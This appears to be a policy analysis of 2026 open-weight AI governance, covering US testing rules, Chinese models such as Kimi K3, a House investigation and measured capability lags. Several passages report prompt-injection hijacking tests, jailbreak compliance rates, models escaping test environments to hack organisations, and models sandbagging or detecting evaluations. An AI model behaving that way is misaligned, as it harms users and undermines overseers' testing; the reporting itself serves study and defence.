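The United States introduced voluntary pre-release testing in the summer of 2026, but only for closed models. Work on the testing sped up in April, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available.

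### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order on testing, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had planned to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

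The order gave agencies 60 days to design the programme, according to the copy in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

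The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on how much computation was used to train it. A capability test could cover a model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro even if its developer used little computation to train it. But because the NSA's threshold is classified, a company has to ask whether its model crosses it.

The order's main purpose is to give defenders a head start. It sets up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) work with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

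Early access for defenders could also work for an open-weight model, because the developer controls the weights until it uploads them. The head start might be more valuable in this case, since nobody can withdraw the model after release. The order does not exclude open models from testing, but it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

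The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the future risk that most concerned NTIA in 2024, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its separate voluntary agreements with developers.

Later in June the government also acted without a company's consent. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both and made changes to meet the objections, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. The developer of an open-weight model could not have disabled or changed copies that people had already downloaded.

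### Kimi K3

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) calls this a first for a Chinese model. The leaderboard covers only one kind of programming, so it does not establish that K3 matched Fable 5 overall. The Straits Times reported more cautiously that K3 came close to the best American models in some areas at a fraction of their price.

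Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, 11 days after the launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Few people can run K3 themselves, because the weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. A user would need at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most customers will therefore pay a company to host the model, though the company need not be Chinese.

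DeepSeek's R1 had already shown that a Chinese developer could publish a strong reasoning model at low cost. K3 raised the possibility that the best model for some paid work was one that anyone could download. Investors became less confident that the American lead would last and questioned the spending on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

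In July, the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that some White House officials and members of Congress had responded by considering proposals to ban or severely restrict open models, which most of Silicon Valley opposed. A ban on American releases would have left K3 available abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese models would have been hard to enforce, though it could have stopped American companies from hosting them openly.

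In July, Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, instead accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly using distillation to copy capabilities from American models. It is unclear how many Blackwell chips the government thinks Moonshot has. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If Moonshot used them all for 57 days, the time DeepSeek took to train V3, it would have about 27 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times what V3's final run needed.

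If Kratsios is right, K3 is partly evidence that export enforcement is weak and that closed models are hard to protect from copying. Neither problem depends on Moonshot's decision to publish the weights, because a Chinese company could smuggle chips, distil an American model and keep the result closed.

### The framework of 4 August

On 4 August the White House presented the finished testing framework to staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. It did not publish the document, so most of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gives the clearest account of the framework's scope. The framework covers closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks, and asks their developers to submit them voluntarily before release.

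Ramkumar's sources expected this to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. They also expected disputes, because companies and officials could interpret "state of the art" differently. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. After Commerce's action against Anthropic, companies had good reason to see the programme as less voluntary than officially stated.

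News reports gave different accounts of which open models were exempt. Ramkumar wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the exemption applied to open models made by American companies. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that officials had told American companies their Chinese rivals' open models would not face testing. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) mentioned no limit by country.

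These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models, as Ramkumar's sources said. It would then exempt all open models, as well as closed Chinese ones. The exemption changes little for Chinese developers, since Moonshot, for example, was never likely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. It matters more for American developers such as Nvidia, because the government could have asked them to take part and chose not to.

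The exemption may also be temporary. Xinhua, citing people who had spoken to American media, reported that open models could face review later if their capabilities increased sharply. The Reuters and Bloomberg stories do not mention this condition, but they do not call the exemption permanent either. The June order itself does not exempt open models, so officials could include them by revising the framework, without a new presidential order.

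### The dispute over the exemption

Officials did not publish their reasons for the exemption, but some of their remarks suggest them. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions. He also warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it. This argument against compulsory rules applies much less to asking Nvidia or Meta to voluntarily lend NSA a model for 30 days.

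A better reason for the exemption is that open models did not yet match the top American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues point out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed that some of their own models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. On this view, officials could start with the most capable models and add open ones if they caught up. The approach depends on someone noticing, before an open-weight model is published, that it has caught up.

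Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent defender of open models in Washington. Earlier in 2026 he signed a letter with Microsoft, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions". The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that this policy would also benefit Nvidia, because open models spread demand for its chips beyond a few large developers. Huang also argues that open models improve security. Defenders can adapt them without a provider's permission, as NTIA noted, but attackers can too.

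Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, and Anthropic declined to sign Huang's letter. He argues that a sufficiently capable open model could help someone use publicly available materials to spread an infectious disease. A model might help a novice understand and combine information that previously took years of training to use, which counters one argument for open release, that dangerous information is already online. How much it would help is uncertain, since the novice would still need laboratory skills. Amodei's company would also gain if reviews slowed its open competitors.

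The August framework would not have addressed his example even if it had covered open models, because it tests only for hacking. An American review would have no authority over a Chinese company that published weights from China. It could still prevent an American developer from publishing a dangerous capability first, and could give hosting companies a reason to refuse certain models.

Five Democratic senators objected to the framework for a different reason. They worried that case-by-case restrictions on American systems would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper, easier to get and more predictable. In a letter on the day of the meeting, they asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed another way to make reviews more consistent, through an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees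 American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say in it. It is unclear whether such a regulator would review open models.

### What CAISI's tests found

The government can still test an open-weight model that is exempt from the framework once anyone can download it. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models this way (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and published the results in September 2025. It ran them on its own servers and compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss.

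The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best at the time, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also tested security by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read during its tasks. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

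CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of them, and the American comparison models complied with 8 per cent. This difference may not matter much to criminals, who can fine-tune the safeguards away. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary companies because it concerns attacks on honest users. For example, an airline whose agent reads customers' emails needs the agent to ignore commands hidden in them.

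CAISI and the House committees measured cost differently, so their findings may not conflict. CAISI compared the cost of completing the benchmarks and found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. The committees compared prices per token across a wide range of models and claimed that American models can cost up to 30 times as much. A model with a higher price per token can still cost less for a given task if it needs fewer tokens. Prices and models have also changed since September 2025, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what a company would save by choosing K3 or V4-Pro.

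Chinese models have since become much better at hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into systems) on its own, about as well as an early version of Mythos. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The committee adds that users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

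Mythos had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the developer's comparison is accurate, defenders had about five months to prepare before everyone had access to a similar capability. The developer is unnamed and probably competes with Zhipu, but NIST's assessment independently supports the view that the model was unusually strong.

The committee also cites attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use these models, but to measure the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with older tools or a jailbroken closed model.

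CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and CISA to issue warnings. For K3, assessors starting at the launch on 16 July could have finished eight days before the weights appeared. They could not have stopped publication, but they could have given network operators a week's notice. If a developer publishes the weights at launch, the warning would come after the first downloads.

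### The House investigation

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the report of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees requested documents from three companies, held briefings and closed roundtables, and consulted AI developers and security executives. According to the Select Committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

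Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". This is consistent with those figures, because Airbnb may use Qwen heavily for support and rely on other models elsewhere.

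IANS reports that engineers at the food delivery company DoorDash had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. The company was using 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it $5,000 or more to run. That implies a total of at least $125,000, which is small for a company of its size, though the total could be far higher. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

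The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor and has belonged to SpaceX since August. It built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX develops the closed Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi.

The committees describe the companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed. All three companies said they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of closed ones. The American action plan had praised the same benefit in July 2025, but the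 models in this case were Chinese.

DoorDash's six-month estimate gives some support to the chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose equipment Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. DoorDash, however, would pay the cost itself. The chairmen's argument about tracing is more persuasive, because a developer can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, whereas people can find a Huawei radio on a tower.

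### How much Americans use Chinese models

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' prompts to whichever model they choose. Uren (2026) reports that 60 per cent of the tokens requested from the United States through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If Chinese models accounted for more than half of those tokens, they handled more than 30 per cent of all US tokens on the service. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms*.

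The committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Companies that run the weights on private servers do not appear in OpenRouter's records. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so sales figures and contracts would not show how much they used the models.

The figures could also overstate American businesses' use of Chinese models. OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to compare models or switch to a cheaper one, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Tokens are an imperfect measure because a cheap model that writes long answers or sorts millions of records can use many more of them than an expensive model doing a few difficult tasks. Dunivin found much lower use in scientific papers, about 9 per cent of those with no visible Chinese link.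 Researchers and programmers have different needs, so the true share for American business could be well above or below either figure.

### The recommendations

The report makes twelve recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The first group contains the proposal closest to the action plan's original aim. The committees want a "national American open-weight AI initiative" that would offer developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Federal agencies would buy the resulting models to provide steady demand.

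The initiative would add the public support and federal purchasing that the 2025 plan lacked. It resembles the ATOM Project's call for a dedicated laboratory, though it could support several developers. The committees also suggest a prize competition like those DARPA runs. Congress would still have to provide the money, though a competition for existing models would cost far less than training a new frontier model.

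Lawful access to frontier models would probably be the most disputed part. It could let American open developers legally distill closed models by training on their outputs. The developers would save on data and research, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping competitors give away some of the capabilities they sell. The government could pay for access or require it as a condition of federal contracts. Either way, open models might catch up with closed ones sooner, which would shorten the warning time that NTIA's monitoring plan depended on.

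The government could also make testing before release a condition of public funding for the models, and the shared evaluation facilities could run the tests. A developer who didn't want government testing could still publish a model without taking the money.

Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several other recommendations to restrict Chinese models: banning them from federal systems and work on federal contracts, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

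The ban would depend on those records. A contractor who used Composer 2 to write software for an agency might not know that Composer 2 began as a Chinese model. Officials would also have to decide when a modified copy stops being Chinese. Counting any trace of Qwen would extend the ban to thousands of derivatives, including many by American researchers, but the ban would have almost no effect if a company could escape it with a little fine-tuning.

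Uren, who wrote about the report for the national security site Lawfare, calls its account of the risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that security tests might miss hidden problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treated its models' outputs as untrusted, checked the files for tampering and used overlapping safeguards. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American open models will lose the market because Chinese ones are cheaper and good enough, so he praises the national initiative and doubts that slowing China down will be enough.

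His criticism of the report's general warnings about hidden behaviour is fair, although CAISI's hijacking results show that models can differ greatly in a risk that testers can measure. The criticism does not address criminals who use Chinese models to attack American networks. Replacing Qwen at Airbnb would not affect them, and they could use any equally capable American model the initiative produced. A domestic alternative would reduce commercial dependence, but reducing the cyber risk requires better defences and testing before release.

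### American open models

American developers also publish open models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, six days after the White House meeting. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites it as an example of a model small enough to run on a personal device. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Thinking Machines Lab has released weights.

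Uren judges these models less capable than the Chinese ones, and Hedlin names K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the leaders. A model that fits on a laptop may still be the better choice for private or offline work, but it would not replace K3 for a company with difficult programming work. The committees' complaint that there is no competitive American alternative therefore applies mainly to larger models.

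Hedlin argues that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority. The White House's August strategy for national security technology does not mention them. Stan notes that the strategy describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission does not rule out support. In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. By then that support consisted largely of public statements and the exemption from testing.

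Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that motive.

### Bans, disclosure and chips

The federal government had already begun to restrict Chinese models when the committees reported. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the committees want to extend it to other Chinese developers. In September, Reuters found that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI alleged that Alibaba had copied Anthropic's technology.

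An agency that runs the weights on its own network avoids the privacy risk, but the model could still be hijacked or give slanted answers on political subjects. The agency could test for both problems, but a ban is simpler to administer than assessing every new Chinese release.

Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that, instead of a ban, the Treasury and OSTP had discussed requiring private companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters the plan was a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

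Disclosure would give customers and officials some of the usage data that OpenRouter cannot provide. But customers who learn that a company uses Qwen still would not know whether their data leave the country, because that depends on who runs the model. Unless the rule also required companies to name the host, Airbnb's notice would look the same as one from a company that sends prompts to a server in China.

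The administration had been more willing to restrict chips. Earlier controls dealt mainly with the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting chips abroad. The interim final rule on remote access that BIS announced in November is meant to close this gap. If the rule works, it will make it harder for Moonshot and its competitors to train a successor to K3, but it cannot affect the copies of K3 already downloaded.

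## What the plans leave out, and whether it matters

A government that wants to manage the risks of open release has to decide how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, who tests the model before publication, which safeguards must survive fine-tuning, what happens after a harmful release, and who is responsible for modified copies. No national action plan answers all five questions. The EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than a plan, comes closest, but it does not say when a model is too dangerous to publish.

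### When weights should stay private

In AGORA's copy of the American plan, the section on national security warns that the most powerful systems may pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends evaluating these systems but does not say what result should stop a release, and the passage on open models leaves the decision about release to the developer. China's global plan of the same month favours tiered safety governance but does not name a tier at which weights should stay private. In the EU, training a model with 10^25 operations triggers extra duties, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger.

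Companies therefore set their own limits. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard among developers, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

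Open models have since reached the general level of capability at which developers of closed models began adding safeguards against biological misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took the precaution of treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and it could filter requests on its own servers. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Only a direct test, not a general score, could show whether K2.6 would help a novice make a pathogen, and the plans specify neither a test nor what result should keep the weights private.

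### How far open models trail closed ones

The American plan calls the risks in American frontier models "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of frontier models.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than the open model with the highest index score. It resampled the benchmark results many times and treated the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

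This test favors open models. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. K2.6, for example, scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap so much that the looser test may count them as level. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

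Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true gap would be nearly eight. The same analysis cautions that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies for open models, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score.

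The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag separately for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

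AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in cybersecurity even when it came out. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises and the simulated networks have no defenders.

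On the short tasks, the lag was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025, but on the simulated networks, GLM-5.2's lag was within that range. AISI may have underestimated the open models slightly, since its staff did not optimise their set-up for them. AISI cautions that the results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

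Later measurements of the lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of hacking ability to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder to rent chips abroad and companies with closed models have improved their defences against distillation.

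| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Barry | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
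| Raschka, December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

None of these figures supports a lag of years. In 2024, Epoch estimated the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so a plan that relied on the upper end of that range would now leave far too little time.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Not every defender gets the whole period. The companies Anthropic chose as partners could start work with Mythos before its wider release, but a small hospital may have to wait for a software supplier to send a patch and then for someone to install it. A few months is enough for software that updates itself, but often not for old equipment that has to keep running.

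Price also affects how many attackers can use a new model. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would not help if V4-Pro stalled at the same step every time, but they would help against many poorly defended targets.

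### Who tests before release

The American plan calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, but the August 2026 framework for pre-release testing exempts open models. The plan also calls for CAISI to check adversaries' models for hidden malicious behaviour, which in practice means testing them once they are available.

In July, for example, AISI announced that it would test the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI evaluated the model together and found it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3 helped with attacks without refusing. If the institutes began testing only after the weights were published, their findings could help network operators prepare but could not affect Moonshot's decision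 to publish.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did worst-case fine-tuning on it, one example of what a test before publication could involve. The fine-tuned model remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what other open models could do in biology.

Epoch's general scores fit that finding. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, below both o3 (147.3) and a Qwen3 model (145.8) that Alibaba had published 11 days before gpt-oss. On this index, gpt-oss was no more capable than what people could already download. The scores do not cover biology or hacking specifically, so OpenAI needed its own tests.

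Worst-case fine-tuning also helps reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary tests may miss because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. AISI's study of deliberate underperformance found that training a model intensively on the dangerous task makes it more likely to show what it can do. But the result estimates the worst case using the methods available at the time, and someone may find better ones after the weights are public. OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release. A government could ask developers to run this kind of test and have CAISI or AISI repeat part of it, but none of the plans calls for this.

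### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The plans do not require any particular safeguard to survive fine-tuning. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk may implicitly cover this for the largest models. The American plan calls for research on robustness and on systems that resist manipulated data, but its sections on evaluation, cybersecurity and biosecurity set no standard for the safeguards in published weights.

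The safeguards in current open models are weak. The open models that AISI tested refused few requests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how finished software functions), but the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard that may last longer. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, using a list of terms to flag suspect documents and a classifier to examine them. Then they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

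The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this, outperforming earlier safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. Filtering leaves much less knowledge to recover than training a model to refuse, which only hides what the model has already learned.

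The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The study also does not show how the models would withstand a well-funded group, because the fine-tuning it tested was cheap. By the rule of thumb used above for training runs, 300 million tokens would take about nine hours on one H100, or roughly $20. A well-funded group would also need the specialist text, which may be harder to get than the chips. Filtering is probably less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge behind them is ordinary programming knowledge that users want a model to have.

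Even so, filtering is specific enough for a government to ask for. It has to happen before training, so the developer must decide on it early. Agencies that give developers free computing time could require filtering for models with strong biological knowledge, as long as researchers who need that knowledge could access an unfiltered version.

### After a harmful release

The American plan's section on incident response aims to ensure that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". It calls for CISA to add AI to its instructions for handling cyber incidents and for response teams to have portable kits. Another section proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share information about threats to AI security. These measures could help after an attack with an open model, but they do not assign anyone to trace altered copies, warn other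 governments or ask hosting sites to remove the weights.

The biosecurity section does more, because its main measure works regardless of which model a person has used. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", a stricter approach than it takes to AI developers. In 2024, NTIA had suggested controlling materials as an alternative to restricting weights. The requirement would not cover private buyers without federal funding, though the plan also calls for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

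China's rules let officials act against an AI service inside the country, but not against copies of a model abroad. A recall ordered by the European Commission would also leave private copies in place. The evidence on lag suggests that this gap matters most for cyberattacks, where defenders have only a few months but can still reduce the harm by fixing software after release. One successful use of a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so even a good response after release is a poor substitute for deciding beforehand.

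The American plan does not directly address modified copies. Its closest passage, on liability in general, calls for the FTC to make sure that its investigations do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". This could reduce the original developer's liability, but it does not assign responsibility to anyone else. The EU guidelines assign responsibility to people who use more than a third of the original training computation to modify a model, but removing safeguards takes far less than that.

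A person who uses a modified model to commit a crime is still liable for the crime. Liability is unclear for the original developer, who may have expected the modification, and for a person who publishes a version without safeguards but never uses it for harm. A narrow rule could cover the publisher by making it an offence to knowingly distribute a version altered for a serious crime. The rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders, but it could give hosting companies a clear reason to remove such versions.

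### Whom withholding delays

Whether these omissions matter depends partly on what a government could achieve by asking a developer to delay a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the case where people can get a similar capability elsewhere, by stealing weights, distilling a closed model or downloading a rival's release.

Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is easy to get; and defenders, such as software maintainers and hospitals. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years.

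He compares keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with almost none. For each policy, welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits and H the flow of harm at time t. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years, and I is a one-off term for irreversible losses, such as those that follow because released weights can't be recalled. Harm rises as adversaries' capability grows relative to defenders', and also includes opportunistic misuse.

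In Commey's model, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access if, and only if, they find substitutes at a faster rate (λ_S) than defenders do (λ_D). The baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year. After a year of withholding, 61 per cent of these adversaries would on average have found a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Immediate release would therefore give new access to the other 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so nearly all of them would gain access. They would gain the most from a release, and they may also be the group that safeguards are best able to deter.

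In a simplified version of the model, release becomes better than control once λ_S exceeds

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the advantage control would have if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they could do with permanent access. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a θ of 0.5, release is better if adversaries would need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, because misuse by opportunists or irreversible losses are more serious, that threshold falls to about 8.6 months. θ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case one policy is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute.

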